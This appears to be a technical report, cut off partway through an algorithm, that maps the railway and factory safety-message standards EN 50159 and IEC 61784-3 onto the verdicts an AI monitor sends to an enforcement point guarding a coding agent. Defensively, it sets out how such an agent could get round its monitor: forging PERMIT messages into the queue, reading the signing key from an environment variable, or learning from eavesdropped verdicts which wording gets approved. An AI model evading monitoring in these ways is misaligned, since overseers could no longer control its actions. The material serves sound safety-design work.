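# Railway and industrial catalogues of message failures, applied to messages from AI monitors to AI agents

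## Safety messages, untrusted channels and monitors of AI agents

EN 50159 and IEC 61784-3 are technical standards for safety messages, which are machine-to-machine messages whose loss, alteration or late arrival could contribute to an accident. CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization, wrote EN 50159 for railway signalling. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote IEC 61784-3 for factories and process plants. Both bodies assume that the network between two safety devices cannot be trusted. They list the ways a message can go wrong on such a network (the railway list has seven, including loss, delay and forgery) and require the devices at the two ends to detect these failures.

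An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions through tools, software or machines, such as running commands, editing files or moving a robot arm. Developers may add a monitor, a separate program or model that watches the agent and judges its actions. The monitor's judgement has no effect until a message delivers it, and that message may cross a network, a queue and several pieces of ordinary software. Railway and factory engineers have long experience with sending safety messages over such channels, but their solutions assume a particular kind of equipment at each end, and neither an AI monitor nor an AI agent is equipment of that kind.

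### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system performing its function correctly. BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), the British publication of the parent standard for railway signalling electronics, covers dangers such as a signal showing green when it should show red. It excludes dangers such as sharp edges, electric voltage and combustible material, which exist regardless of the equipment's function.

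The January 2025 draft of CENELEC's *EN 50159:2026* (2026) defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable levels of risk". The engineer therefore has to show that dangerous failures are rare enough, not that they are impossible. How rare they must be depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4. *Adaptive Communication Protocols* (Schwarz and Börcsök, 2024) tabulates the limits and the share of them allowed for the communication channel.

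| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour, whole safety function | Dangerous failures per hour, communication channel |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | below 10⁻⁸ | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | below 10⁻⁶ | below 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 | below 10⁻⁵ | below 10⁻⁷ |

At SIL 4, the whole function must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours of continuous running, or about 11,400 years. Communication may account for one per cent of that failure rate, and the rest is for sensors, computers, brakes and other components.

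A SIL is more than a failure rate, because CENELEC's *EN 50159:2010* (2010) defines it by the required degree of confidence in a system "with respect to systematic failures". A random failure occurs by chance in time, as when a component ages or thermal noise flips a bit, and engineers can count such failures and give them a probability. A systematic failure, such as one caused by a programming mistake, recurs whenever a particular combination of inputs or conditions recurs. Running two copies of the same faulty program gives no protection, because both fail together, and an hourly failure rate means little unless someone knows how often the triggering input occurs. Safety engineers therefore address systematic faults mainly through rules on specification, review and testing during development. When a language model misjudges a certain kind of command, the fault is mostly systematic, although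 random sampling of the model's output adds some chance.

When a safety device detects a fault, it brings the system into a safe state, in which some functions are reduced or gone but nobody is in danger. For a train this usually means standing still, and for an AI agent the obvious counterpart is a pause. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, warns that stopping at once can itself be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in contact with a person, and that the right reaction may be a controlled transition that depends on the task. Pausing a software agent is generally less harmful, but an agent that halts midway through moving a database may leave the service in a worse condition than if it had finished the move or never started it.

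### Black channels and white channels

Engineers can send a safety message across a network in two ways. In a white channel, they design, build and validate every relevant piece of hardware and software under IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. In a black channel, they do without evidence that the network meets that standard and put all the safety checks in the devices at its ends.

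The current consolidated text of IEC 61784-3 (IEC, 2024) defines a black channel as a communication system with "one or more elements without evidence of design or validation" under IEC 61508. A channel that works flawlessly for years is still black if it lacks this evidence, and engineers may not rely on it in the safety argument. Similarly, in CENELEC's vocabulary, something is trusted when engineers use its properties as evidence in the safety demonstration. Railway engineers also use "grey channel", which according to Schwarz and Börcsök means much the same as the industrial "black channel".

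The black channel is attractive because ordinary cables and switches can carry both safety traffic and everything else, whereas a white channel requires a plant to keep separate devices for each. CENELEC gives the example of a train whose onboard equipment all shares one data bus. The bus carries train control messages (usually at SIL 4), automatic driving data (often at SIL 2) and diagnostic data with no safety role.

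The code that makes this possible is the safety communication layer. At the sending end it adds extra fields to each message. At the receiving end it checks those fields, and if a check fails it discards the message or triggers the move to the safe state. The network in between only has to carry the bits. Four properties are at stake:

- authenticity: the message comes from the source it names;
- integrity: the content is complete and unaltered;
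- timeliness: the message is available when the receiver needs it;
- sequence: messages arrive in the order in which the sender sent them.

A white channel is hardly an option for a monitor of AI agents, because somebody would have to validate the operating system, the cloud network, the message queue and every library on the route. The black channel requires much less validation, which is a large part of its appeal here.

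CENELEC also sorts networks into three categories. In Category 1, which is closed, the number of connectable devices is known and fixed, the physical characteristics do not change over the system's life, and the risk of unauthorised access is negligible. Category 2 is open, with unknown users and routes, but the risk of unauthorised access is still negligible. Category 3 is also open, but the risk is not negligible, and someone may enter the network with malicious intent. Most agent deployments would belong in one of the open categories. If an agent can run shell commands on the same machine that carries the monitor's messages, Category 3 is the prudent assumption, even though the standard's definition of unauthorised access refers only to "persons".

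### The two standards and their editions

CENELEC issued the railway rules in 2001 as two documents, EN 50159-1 for closed networks and EN 50159-2 for open ones. It merged them into a single standard in September 2010 and amended it in 2020. A new edition has now replaced that text. Its formal vote was complete by 8 May 2026, and publication was scheduled for 9 July. The Norwegian electrotechnical standards body lists the edition as published, with a date of July 2026 (NEK, 2026). The Estonian standards body lists it as valid in Estonia from 1 September 2026 (EVS, 2026). The new edition leaves the specific cybersecurity requirements for Category 3 networks to separate standards.

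The new edition will take a while to reach working railways. The parent standard EN 50129, whose new edition appeared in May 2026, still refers to EN 50159:2010 for communication requirements. CENELEC's draft proposed allowing 36 months to withdraw conflicting national standards, and systems that authorities accepted under earlier editions do not have to change unless someone modifies or extends them.

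IEC 61784-3 dates from 2007 and covers fieldbuses, the industrial networks that link controllers with sensors, valves and motors. The general part sets out the principles, and companion parts specify safety protocols for particular product families such as PROFINET and EtherCAT. IEC published the fourth edition in February 2021, an amendment in February 2024 and a consolidated text in April 2024. Under the fourth edition, designers must use an extended method to estimate how often faulty messages go undetected. The method covers timeliness and authenticity as well as data integrity. The amendment adds a model for faults that damage several neighbouring bits at once.

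According to IEC, putting one of these safety protocols into a standard device does not make it a safety device, and the SIL that a system can claim depends on how its builders have implemented the protocol in it. The protocol protects a value in transit, while the equipment that produces the value is responsible for whether it should be sent.

### Monitor messages and who reads them

A monitor message is any message from the monitor that should change what the agent does. It may permit an action or put it on hold, stop the agent, or warn it of a danger. An agent that may act until it receives a stop message keeps running if that message is lost, while an agent that must receive a permit message before acting waits if the permit is lost. Railways strongly prefer designs in which silence means stop, and this makes sense for agents too wherever a delay does less harm than a wrong action.

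They also differ in who reads them. One possible reader is an enforcement point, ordinary code outside the model that blocks or releases the agent's actions. It compares the message's fields against fixed rules. If the verdict is missing or the check value is wrong, the action does not run, even if the agent has written a justification for it. An enforcement point resembles the receiver that railway engineers assume, and it can host a safety communication layer with little difficulty.

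The other reader is the agent's language model. Software inserts the monitor's message into the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The warning then sits among the user's instructions, the contents of files and the results of earlier tool calls. Code can verify the message before inserting it, but no fields are compared afterwards. The warning's effect then depends on how the model weighs it against the other text, so a warning can pass every check that EN 50159 describes and still have no effect.

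Many designs would sensibly use both readers, the enforcement point and the agent. The enforcement point blocks the action, and the agent receives a line of text about the block so that it can look for another way to finish its work. Under the standards, these are two messages with different receivers and quite different guarantees, even if both come from one decision by the monitor.

### A coding agent and its monitor

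In the running example, a coding agent is cleaning up a company's software repository. It acts by proposing tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command or change a file. An enforcement point intercepts each call before it runs and sends a copy to a monitor, a language model on another machine. The monitor reads the call and the recent history of the session, then replies with one of three verdicts. PERMIT releases only that call. HOLD keeps it waiting, typically until a person has looked at it. STOP puts the session into its safe state, in which the enforcement point releases no further calls and suspends any running calls that it can suspend without damage.

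Suppose the agent proposes to delete a directory named "old-builds". The monitor's reply has seven fields.

| Field | Example value | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Source | monitor-2 | the monitor that sent the message |
| Destination | gate-7 | the enforcement point that should act on it |
| Sequence number | 1842 | one higher than in the monitor's previous message to this destination |
| Time | 14:03:07.250 UTC | the moment of sending |
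| Fingerprint | 9f3c…e1 | a short value computed from the full text of the proposed call |
| Verdict | PERMIT | the monitor's decision |
| Check value | 5b07…a4 | a value computed from all the other fields |

A signalling engineer would recognise five of these fields. CENELEC calls such fields additional data, because the receiving application uses them only to check or control the transmission. The verdict is the user data, the content being delivered. The fingerprint ties the verdict to one exact call. If the agent changes even the directory name, the enforcement point computes a different fingerprint from the new call, and the old PERMIT no longer matches. The check value is broadly either a cyclic redundancy check (CRC) or a message authentication code (MAC). A CRC is a calculation that anyone can repeat, and it is good for detecting accidental damage. A MAC also needs a secret key, so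 a party without the key cannot produce a valid one.

The monitor also sends a regular sign of life, say every two seconds, with the same fields except for the fingerprint and the verdict. The sign of life is needed for calls that are already running, since a missing PERMIT only keeps new calls from starting. If the monitor crashes ten minutes into an agent's two-hour job, it can't send a STOP, and the enforcement point can detect the crash only from the missing signs of life.

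A PERMIT can be a mistake even when every field is correct. For example, "old-builds" might hold the only copy of last year's release, and the monitor might lack that information. The survey of embodied systems calls this problem in robots an "action-consequence gap". The same command has different consequences in different circumstances, so nobody can judge it from the command alone. Much the same is true of a file system, because the fingerprint fixes the text of the command but not the contents of the directory.

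CENELEC acknowledges this boundary. In the draft, the main hazard is that the receiver does not obtain a valid message, and a message is valid when its "form" meets the specified requirements. The definition of authenticity has also narrowed. In 2010 it required information to be valid and have a known origin, while the draft requires only the known origin. The draft also explicitly states that compliance does not protect against misuse, intentional or not, "coming from authorized sources". That problem belongs to the safety case, the documented argument under EN 50129 that the system as a whole is safe.

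For a railway this division of labour is reasonable, because the sender is a signalling computer developed under strict rules to the required SIL. An AI monitor has not been developed this way. In a hypothetical but plausible case, an agent proposes one harmful call per hour and the monitor wrongly permits one in a thousand of them. Harmful calls then get through at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour, a hundred times the limit for SIL 1, even if the channel loses and corrupts nothing. The receivers also differ, because a train's onboard computer applies the brake when a check fails, whereas a language model that receives a warning as text may overlook it, misread it or, if it has something to gain from the blocked action, look for a way round it.

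The standards' four properties were meant for systems in which engineers had good reason to believe the sender's output and could count on the receiver to react. The question is which of those properties still hold, and how much safety they provide, when the sender is a fallible model and the receiver is an AI agent or the software around it.

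## Seven ways a message can fail, and how the standards derived them

The seven message errors in EN 50159 are repetition, deletion, insertion, resequencing, corruption, delay and masquerade. CENELEC's railway signalling committee derived them by hazard analysis, in which engineers start from a dangerous condition, look for its causes and set requirements that keep the risk acceptable. The Dutch edition of the standard, NEN's *Railway applications* (2010), reproduces the 2010 text unchanged and explains the derivation in its informative Annex A, which offers guidance but imposes no requirements. Anyone applying the list to an AI monitor's messages also needs the derivation, because it rests on assumptions about sender and receiver that the list leaves out.

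### From the main hazard to the errors

The analysis starts from a single main hazard, that the receiver fails to obtain a message that is valid in authenticity, integrity, sequence and timeliness. The 2001 edition for open networks, published in Slovenia as SIST's *Railway applications* (2002), instead described the hazard as failure to obtain an "authentic (and consequently valid) message". This wording implies that a train could act on any message that really came from the signalling computer. The same inference fails for an AI monitor, because its genuine messages can still be mistaken.

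The committee next defines a message as useful information that a source sends for delivery within a time Δt of the start of transmission, so information that arrives later doesn't fully meet the definition. A message stream is an ordered set of messages. For any receiver and time window, there is exactly one correct stream, provided that nothing fails and nobody attacks the system or operates it wrongly. The rest of the derivation compares this stream with the one that arrives, starting with the number of messages in each.

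If the receiver gets more messages than expected, the cause is either repetition or insertion. Repetition means that the receiver gets the same message more than once. In NEN's text, an attacker copies the message "Maximum speed: 250 km/h" and replays it while the train is in a slow section. A hardware fault that resends an old message would have the same effect. Insertion means that an additional, foreign message enters the stream. An attacker can insert one on purpose, or an authorised third party can accidentally send one into the traffic between two other parties.

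Deletion means that fewer messages arrive than expected. The committee's examples are losing "Emergency Stop" and losing "Maximum speed: 250 km/h". A train that misses the first message runs on towards an obstacle, while one that misses the second presumably keeps to a lower speed and arrives late. The committee notes that deletion can be harmless if designers have built the system so that a missing message creates no hazard.

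The number of messages can also be right while something else is wrong, and this branch yields four errors:

- Resequencing changes the order of the messages, for example because an attacker forces one of them onto a different route through the network.
- Delay means that a message takes longer than Δt. Ordinary traffic may have overloaded the network, or an attacker may have flooded it with bogus messages.
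- Corruption alters the content. Electromagnetic interference may turn a message into another formally correct one, or an attacker may change "Maximum speed: 30 km/h" to 250 km/h.
- Masquerade means that the receiver is wrong about who sent the message, as when an attacker poses as one of two parties who exchange safety data.

The branches overlap. The standard defines a masqueraded message as a type of inserted message, so it should belong with the surplus messages. It fits the branch with the right number of messages only if the forgery replaces a genuine one. A deletion and an insertion together also leave the total unchanged, and the committee notes that even a single message can have several errors at once. Counting messages therefore helps engineers list the possible kinds of error, but a receiver can't use it to tell which have occurred.

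Counting also works only when the expected messages are known in advance. In the running example, the enforcement point should receive one verdict for each tool call and a sign of life every two seconds, but it cannot predict when a STOP will be sent. If a STOP is lost, the number of messages received still matches the number expected. The enforcement point can detect the loss only when the next message arrives with a gap in the sequence numbers, which takes about two seconds if the signs of life continue. Without them, the loss could go undetected until the agent's next call.

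### The errors in the coding agent's session

The table shows what each error would look like for the coding agent, whose monitor (monitor-2) sends verdicts to an enforcement point (gate-7). Each row assumes that gate-7 reads only the verdict and the call's fingerprint, because checks on the other fields are among the defences against these errors.

| Message error | What happens to the monitor message | Consequence |
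|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The PERMIT for deleting "old-builds" arrives again a day later, when the agent has just proposed the same command a second time. | The fingerprint matches, but the directory now holds new files. They disappear without a fresh judgement. |
| Deletion | A STOP drops out of an overfull message queue. | A harmful job keeps running. |
| Insertion | A test copy of the monitor replays the same session and accidentally sends its PERMIT to the live queue. | gate-7 releases a call that the live monitor is still examining. |
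| Resequencing | The monitor sends a PERMIT and corrects it to HOLD a moment later, but the HOLD arrives first. | If gate-7 follows the latest message, the call runs. |
| Corruption | A memory fault changes the code for HOLD into the code for PERMIT. | The call runs before any person has looked at it. |
| Delay | A STOP arrives forty seconds late. | The running command has already removed the files. |
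| Masquerade | A script that the agent started writes a PERMIT into the queue and names monitor-2 as the source. | gate-7 takes the forgery for the monitor's verdict. |

Deletion and delay are dangerous here mainly when they affect a STOP message. In the other five rows, the agent acts on a PERMIT that should not have counted. A design in which the agent stops when it receives no message removes the danger of deletion and most delays, but it doesn't protect against a PERMIT that is old, foreign, altered or forged. A late PERMIT can also do harm if the files have changed since the monitor looked at them.

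Lost permits also cause problems. The standard's definition of message errors includes failures that only reduce the system's availability, as well as those that could be dangerous. Just as a train that stops too often annoys passengers, an agent that spends half the day waiting for lost permits may annoy its operators. If they become annoyed enough to switch off the enforcement point, the lost permits will have led to a safety problem.

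### The industrial list

For factory networks, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2024) lists eight errors: corruption, unintended repetition, incorrect sequence, loss, unacceptable delay, insertion, masquerade and addressing. The railway standard lists seven. The IEC headings have not changed since *Industrial communication networks* (2010). Most of the differences from the railway list are in the names. "Loss" corresponds to deletion and "incorrect sequence" to resequencing. The adjectives in "unintended repetition" and "unacceptable delay" are sensible, since some protocols repeat messages on purpose and every network delays them a little.

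An addressing error occurs when a genuine message reaches a participant it was not meant for. The railway committee has no separate name for this, but its scheme can describe it as a deletion at the right receiver and an insertion at the wrong one. A separate name is useful because the message may be otherwise flawless. The OPC Foundation, an industry consortium, publishes a safety protocol for factory equipment. Its *5.3 Safety measures* tabulates which of the protocol's measures detect which of the eight errors. Only identifiers for the sending device detect an addressing error, while the running number, the timeout and the data integrity check all miss it.

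A company with many agents could easily run into this case. Suppose a hundred coding agents start from the same template and propose the same clean-up command, each in a different repository. A PERMIT meant for gate-7 ends up at gate-9. It comes from the real monitor, its content is intact and it is on time. The fingerprint also matches, because the text of the command is identical, so gate-9 can detect the mistake only from the destination field.

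The two catalogues also use the word "masquerade" differently. IEC excludes security from its series, yet it lists masquerade among the topics for which designers estimate a residual error rate, the hourly rate at which faulty messages pass every check. That rate makes sense for accidents, as when a stray message from ordinary equipment happens to look like a safety message. In 2010 the railway committee still counted a receiver mistaking an unknown user's message for one from the intended source as a form of masquerade. But the January 2025 draft of the new edition, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2025), restricts the term to messages that somebody "intentionally designed" to look authentic, so an accidental mix-up would now presumably be an insertion.

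The word "intentionally" is hard to apply to AI agents. A coding agent might write a log file in the same format as the monitor's verdicts, and another program might forward a line of it to gate-7. It is hard to establish whether a language model intended this, and gate-7 doesn't need that information. It is more practical to ignore intent and call a message a masquerade whenever it looks like the monitor's but something else produced it.

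CENELEC changed another term in the draft but kept the same seven items. In 2010 the committee called the seven errors "threats" when it looked at them from the network's side, and each threat corresponded to exactly one message error. The draft reserves "threat" for cybersecurity and uses "basic message errors" throughout.

### From causes back to errors

The committee also derived the list in the opposite direction, from causes to errors. It divided the world into the network and its environment and asked what could go wrong in each.

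For the network, the committee looked for hazards at each stage of the equipment's life. Mistakes in design and manufacture lead to systematic hardware and software failures. Installation can leave broken wires, misaligned antennas and wrongly connected cables. In operation, components age and fail at random, and maintenance staff may use uncalibrated instruments or fit the wrong replacement part. The committee expected no communication hazards from decommissioning.

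Physical causes in the environment include electromagnetic interference, heat, lightning, fire and earthquakes. The human causes are operators, authorised users, maintenance staff, saboteurs and intruders. According to a footnote in NEN's text, a saboteur wants to change the network and does not care what the line carries, whereas an intruder leaves the network alone and uses it to gain some advantage. An agent that forges a PERMIT to finish its task would behave like an intruder, although it has legitimate access like an authorised user. The committee assigns only human mistakes and overloading to authorised users, because it leaves their deliberate misuse to the safety case.

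The results are in a table that matches 25 causes to the seven errors. It marks deletion for 23 of the causes, so almost anything that goes wrong with a network can lose a message. It marks masquerade for only two, unauthorised changes to software and the transmission of unauthorised messages. The committee recorded only the primary effects of each cause and gave no probabilities.

Much of this applies to agents, but the emphasis changes. Earthquakes and ageing cables are mostly the cloud provider's concern. Software matters more, because it makes up much more of the route between a monitor and an enforcement point than it does of a track circuit. The row for systematic software failure has marks for every error except masquerade. A typical example is a message queue that delivers some items twice after a restart. Overloading, which has marks for deletion and delay, can happen when several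 hundred agents start at the same moment.

The table's row for listening to the channel without permission is empty, because eavesdropping causes none of the seven errors and the messages still arrive as they should. The committee argued that the danger comes from unauthorised messages the eavesdropper may later send, and it treated confidentiality as a separate requirement outside the standard. This argument is less convincing when the messages go to an AI agent. If the agent can read the monitor's verdicts and reasons, it may learn which wording of a command tends to receive a PERMIT, and it can use that knowledge without forging any messages.

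### Whether the list is complete

The committee went through the causes and found no errors beyond the seven. It concluded that this proves the list is exhaustive, and that the agreement between the two derivations confirms that the work is valid.

That is too strong, because the list of causes is open-ended. The committee invites engineers to add others for their own application, and a check against an incomplete list of causes cannot prove that the list of errors is complete. The table also lacks rows for two causes that the annex names a few pages earlier, loss of performance and incorrect software upgrades. Both would probably fit under the existing headings, but software upgrades matter for AI agents because their models and tools may change every few weeks.

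The two derivations are not independent either. The same committee carried out both, and when it filled in the table it already had seven columns to choose from, with none for "something else". People who sort causes into ready-made categories tend to find that the categories suffice. The committee is more cautious in the main part of the standard, where it requires a separate analysis for each project and warns that the method in the annex will not necessarily be complete on its own.

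A simpler argument for completeness does not depend on a list of causes. One can turn any stream the monitor sent into any stream the enforcement point received by deleting the messages that did not arrive as sent and inserting the ones that arrived instead. A corrupted message is a deletion of the original plus an insertion of the altered version, and a late message is a deletion of the punctual one plus an insertion of the late one. Deletion and insertion therefore cover every possible difference between the two streams. The other five names are still useful because old, damaged and forged messages require different defences.

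This argument doesn't depend on wires or weather, so it applies to PERMIT and STOP as well as it does to speed limits. To that extent, the railway list transfers to AI monitors without loss, but the argument's limits transfer too. A message error is a difference between the stream sent and the stream received, so if monitor-2 misjudges a command and sends PERMIT where HOLD would have been right, the two streams match and no message error has occurred. The comparison also ends at reception. An enforcement point that accepts a STOP and then fails to carry it out has received a valid message, and so has a language model that reads a warning and continues as before.

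Treating a mistaken PERMIT as a kind of corruption would blur the term. A receiver detects corruption by comparing the content with redundant data that the sender computed from it. If the monitor itself chooses the wrong verdict, it computes the check value from that verdict, and the two match.

### Three categories of network

How seriously designers must take each error depends on the network's category. A Category 1 network must have a fixed number of devices, constant characteristics and a negligible risk of unauthorised access. If the risk of unauthorised access is not negligible, the network belongs in Category 3, even if it meets the other two conditions. If the risk is negligible but the network fails either of the other conditions, it belongs in Category 2. The table combines the examples and the rough guidance on countermeasures in NEN's edition.

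| Category | Railway examples | Errors that need strong countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (closed) | the short air gap between a transponder on the track and the train's antenna; a data bus inside one safety system | corruption |
| 2 (open, negligible risk of unauthorised access) | a wide-area network that belongs to the railway; a leased point-to-point line | repetition, deletion, insertion, corruption, delay |
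| 3 (open, unauthorised access possible) | the internet; Wi-Fi; GSM-R, the railways' mobile radio system | all seven |

A railway's own network can still fall into Category 3. GSM-R is for railway use, but anyone with a suitable transmitter can reach its radio channel. The guidance is also slightly inconsistent about masquerade. In the main text, masquerade applies to all open networks, but the annex allows designers to neglect it in Category 2. For agents, the main text is safer to follow, because the judgement that unauthorised access is negligible may be wrong.

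CENELEC's 2025 draft tightened the preconditions. Designers of a closed network must now fix the type of connectable devices as well as their number. If they connect it to any other network, even a closed one, they must recheck all three preconditions. In Category 2, they must review the risk of unauthorised access at least after every change to the network or its participants. A railway may make such changes a few times a year, but an agent can install a package, start a background service and connect to a new tool within a single session. Each of these may add a participant to the channel.

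The committee did not have AI agents in mind, so an agent deployment has to be classified by the preconditions for each category. In the simplest arrangement, the monitor, the enforcement point and the agent's software run in one process, and a verdict is the return value of a function. This resembles the data bus inside a single system, and may not count as a transmission system at all. Category 1 is defensible if the agent has a short, fixed list of tools and none of them can execute code. But if the agent can run its own code inside that process, the code can overwrite the verdict in memory before the enforcement point reads it. The channel is then in Category 3, even though the verdict never leaves the process.

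On a single host with separate processes, messages pass through a local socket, a pipe or a file. The set of programs on such a machine is rarely fixed and its operating system receives updates, so Category 1 usually does not apply. The choice between Categories 2 and 3 depends on permissions. Category 2 is plausible if the monitor and the enforcement point run under an account that the agent cannot use and the agent has no administrator rights. If they share an account with an agent that can run shell commands, any command may read or write the channel.

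The committee gives the public internet as an example of Category 3. A private virtual network in the cloud looks more like the railway's wide-area network and might qualify for Category 2. However, a railway's network consists largely of cables and cabinets, whereas a virtual network is a set of configuration entries that anyone with the right credentials can change in seconds. A coding agent often works in repositories whose scripts and settings files contain such credentials. Unless someone has checked that the agent can't obtain them, the risk of unauthorised access is hard to call negligible.

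In the running example, the monitor is on another machine and the agent runs commands, so Category 3 is the right starting point. The system's designers could argue for Category 2 if they moved gate-7 out of the environment where the agent's commands run and made sure that environment had no route to the monitor's queue. They would have to repeat the argument whenever someone gave the agent a new tool.

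## The defences and which failure each one detects

EN 50159:2010 lists eight defences: sequence number, time stamp, time-out, source and destination identifiers, feedback message, identification procedure, safety code and cryptographic techniques. A project doesn't have to use all eight, but its safety case must name a defence or combination of defences for every message error that the channel can produce. Designers may also add their own defences if the safety case includes an analysis of how well they work (NEN, 2010). The fingerprint in the running example would need such an analysis, because it isn't on the list.

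The defences have to work independently of the network's own checks, even where they duplicate them. TCP, the internet's usual transport protocol, numbers its data and resends lost pieces, but only within a single connection. If a message queue accepts a STOP over a flawless connection and then crashes and loses it, gate-7 doesn't receive the STOP even though TCP has worked correctly.

For a closed network (Category 1), the standard allows a smaller set of defences: a safety code, a sequence number or time stamp if the application needs one, and identifiers if there is more than one sender or receiver.

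### Order and time

A sequence number is a running number that the sender adds to each message. The receiver compares it with the last number it accepted. A number that has already appeared indicates a repetition, a jump indicates a deletion, and a number out of turn indicates a resequencing. An inserted message usually has a number that doesn't fit the sequence. The number doesn't show when a message was sent, so a receiver will accept a stream that runs ten minutes late if the order is right.

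The safety case must justify the length of the number, its starting value, its roll-over and how the two ends recover after an interruption. A 16-bit counter has 65,536 values, so with one sign of life every two seconds it returns to its starting value after about 36 hours. A PERMIT recorded on Monday morning would fit the sequence again on Tuesday evening. A 32-bit counter lasts about 272 years at the same rate. If monitor-2 restarts at 1 after an interruption while gate-7 expects 45,001, gate-7 rejects every message. If gate-7 instead accepts any number after an interruption, it can accept an old PERMIT.

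A time stamp records when the sender sent the message. The receiver compares it with its own clock and rejects the message if the difference is too large. This detects repetition, resequencing and delay, but not deletion, since a message that never arrives has no stamp to check. If the stamps show only whole seconds, the receiver cannot tell from them whether a PERMIT or a HOLD sent in the same second came first, so the designers also need sequence numbers.

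The safety case for a time stamp mostly concerns the clocks, including their resolution, accuracy and range, and how closely they agree. If gate-7's clock runs a minute behind the monitor's, a PERMIT that is 61 seconds old appears to be one second old. With double time stamping, the two clocks need not agree, because each side returns the other's stamps and checks its own returned stamps against its own clock. The safety case must also cover the delay between obtaining the information and stamping it, and the delay between checking the stamp and using the information. Both delays are easy to overlook and can be long with an AI monitor.

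With a time-out, the receiver measures the time since the last valid message and assumes an error if it exceeds a set limit, so messages need no extra field. This detects delay and a dead connection, but it misses a single lost message if others keep arriving. Only messages that have passed the other checks may restart the timer. Otherwise, a fault that keeps repeating an old sign-of-life message would hide the monitor's crash. The safety case has to justify the acceptable delay and the accuracy of the timer. For an agent, the acceptable delay depends on how much damage a command can do per second, which developers may never have measured.

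### Sender and receiver

Source and destination identifiers are names or numbers that the receiver compares with the ones it expects. A source identifier detects an inserted message only if the message comes from a source that doesn't belong on the connection. A destination identifier detects a message that has reached the wrong participant, such as the PERMIT for gate-7 that ended up at gate-9. Neither detects a message whose sender has copied a valid identifier. The safety case must show that the identifiers are unique in the entire transmission system and that the field is large enough. Uniqueness is easy to get wrong with AI agents, because developers often start them from copies of one template, and every copy may contain an enforcement point called gate-7.

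A feedback message goes from the receiver back to the sender. It can contain the original content, something derived from it, or the receiver's own data. In NEN's text, a return channel makes other defences possible, such as confirming reception or synchronising clocks, but it is not itself a defence and has no safety requirements of its own. The running example already uses feedback in one direction. The monitor computes a fingerprint from the text it received, and gate-7 compares this with the fingerprint of the text it sent. If a fault on the way to the monitor changes "old-builds" to "builds", the two fingerprints differ and the PERMIT releases nothing.

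A bare acknowledgement of a STOP confirms that gate-7 has the message, but the job may still be running. To show whether the job has stopped, gate-7 would have to add local information, such as a list of the processes that are still active.

An identification procedure establishes that the two parties are the intended ones. In the simple version, they exchange identifiers. In the dynamic version, one side sends a value that the other must transform and return, which shows that the partner also behaves as expected. For example, gate-7 could send a random number, and the monitor could return a MAC computed from it with their shared key. A check made only at the start of a session does not protect against a later change of partner. The reply also proves only that the sender has the key, and the program using that key may be running an outdated model or the wrong instructions. The standard leaves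 the detailed requirements to the application's safety specification.

### Content and keys

A safety code is redundant data computed from the message. The receiver repeats the computation and compares the results to detect corruption. The safety code must differ from the network's own codes, because an identical code would miss the same faults. If both are cyclic redundancy checks (CRCs), they need different polynomials (the fixed patterns that define the calculation), and the safety analysis excludes any factors the polynomials share.

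The safety case must cover systematic damage as well as random bit errors. The standard's minimum list includes an interrupted line, a message of all zeros or all ones, an inverted message, bursts of errors and repeated error patterns. Designers of agent software could add to this list a truncated record, an empty string and a field that has reverted to its default value. The probability that random damage goes undetected depends mainly on the length of the code. No safety code can detect an old message that arrives with its original, correct check value.

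Safety messages must also have a different structure from ordinary ones on the same network, so that corruption can't turn an ordinary message into a safety message. A coding agent's log file that uses the same format as the monitor's verdicts would violate this rule.

Cryptographic techniques protect against deliberate forgery. NEN's text gives three arrangements: a safety code that is itself cryptographic, encryption of the message after the sender has added the safety code, or a separate cryptographic code in addition to the safety code. In the first and third, the added value can be a MAC. A CRC uses no key, so attackers have been able to forge messages in protocols that rely on a CRC. A MAC is still valid when somebody replays the message, so cryptography doesn't replace the sequence number or the time stamp.

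The calculation may include implicit data, which both ends know but do not transmit. If the monitor and gate-7 both include the repository's name in the calculation, a PERMIT for the same command in another repository fails the check, even if the two enforcement points accidentally share a name and a key.

Here the safety case must justify the algorithm, the key length, how often the keys change, where they are stored and how the operator distributes and revokes them. It must also describe the potential attacker's motivation, money and technical means, and how these may develop during the system's lifetime. Railway systems have long lifetimes and human attackers, but for an agent deployment the description would have to cover the agent itself and any model that may replace it, perhaps within months. Key storage is the most immediate problem, because if the agent's commands can read the key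 from an environment variable, the agent can sign messages as the monitor.

### The matrix of errors and defences

The table reproduces the matrix from NEN's text. X means the defence can protect against the error, and (X) means the protection is partial or depends on the application.

| Message error | Sequence number | Time stamp | Time-out | Identifiers | Feedback message | Identification procedure | Safety code | Cryptographic techniques |
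|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | X | X | | | | | | |
| Deletion | X | | | | | | | |
| Insertion | X | | | (X) | (X) | (X) | | |
| Resequencing | X | X | | | | | | |
| Corruption | | | | | | | X | X |
| Delay | | X | X | | | | | |
| Masquerade | | | | | (X) | (X) | | X |

A sequence number, a time-out and a cryptographic code together have a mark in every row, but a mark only means that the defence can help. Deletion has only one mark, for the sequence number, which cannot detect the loss of the last message in a stream.

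In the corresponding table for OPC UA Safety, the safety protocol of the OPC Foundation, the time-out is also marked as detecting loss. This is probably because the receiver expects a reply to every request, so a lost reply always leaves it waiting. The railway matrix also has to cover streams in which the receiver doesn't know when the next message is due. The OPC Foundation credits its running number, identifiers and CRC with detecting masquerade, while the railway committee gives none of these a mark for it. The OPC Foundation's marks are reasonable for accidental mix-ups but too optimistic for an agent that can write to the channel.

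The 2026 edition may have changed individual marks. CENELEC's January 2025 draft kept the clauses on specific defences and their applicability, but its architecture has "access control functions" where the 2010 text had cryptographic techniques. A new note allows a MAC with a fixed key to serve as a safety code if it meets the same requirements as any other safety code. The draft also dropped the annex of worked examples, one of which this report uses later.

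### An algorithm for the enforcement point

Gate-7 stores the last sequence number it accepted, called N, and a list of the calls that are waiting for a verdict. For this example, assume that a message may be at most two seconds old and that the time-out is five seconds. When a message arrives, gate-7 works through these steps:

1. Recompute the check value, here a MAC, with the secret key. If it differs, discard the message and log an error.
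2. Compare the source with monitor-2 and the destination with gate-7. If either differs, discard the message and log an error.
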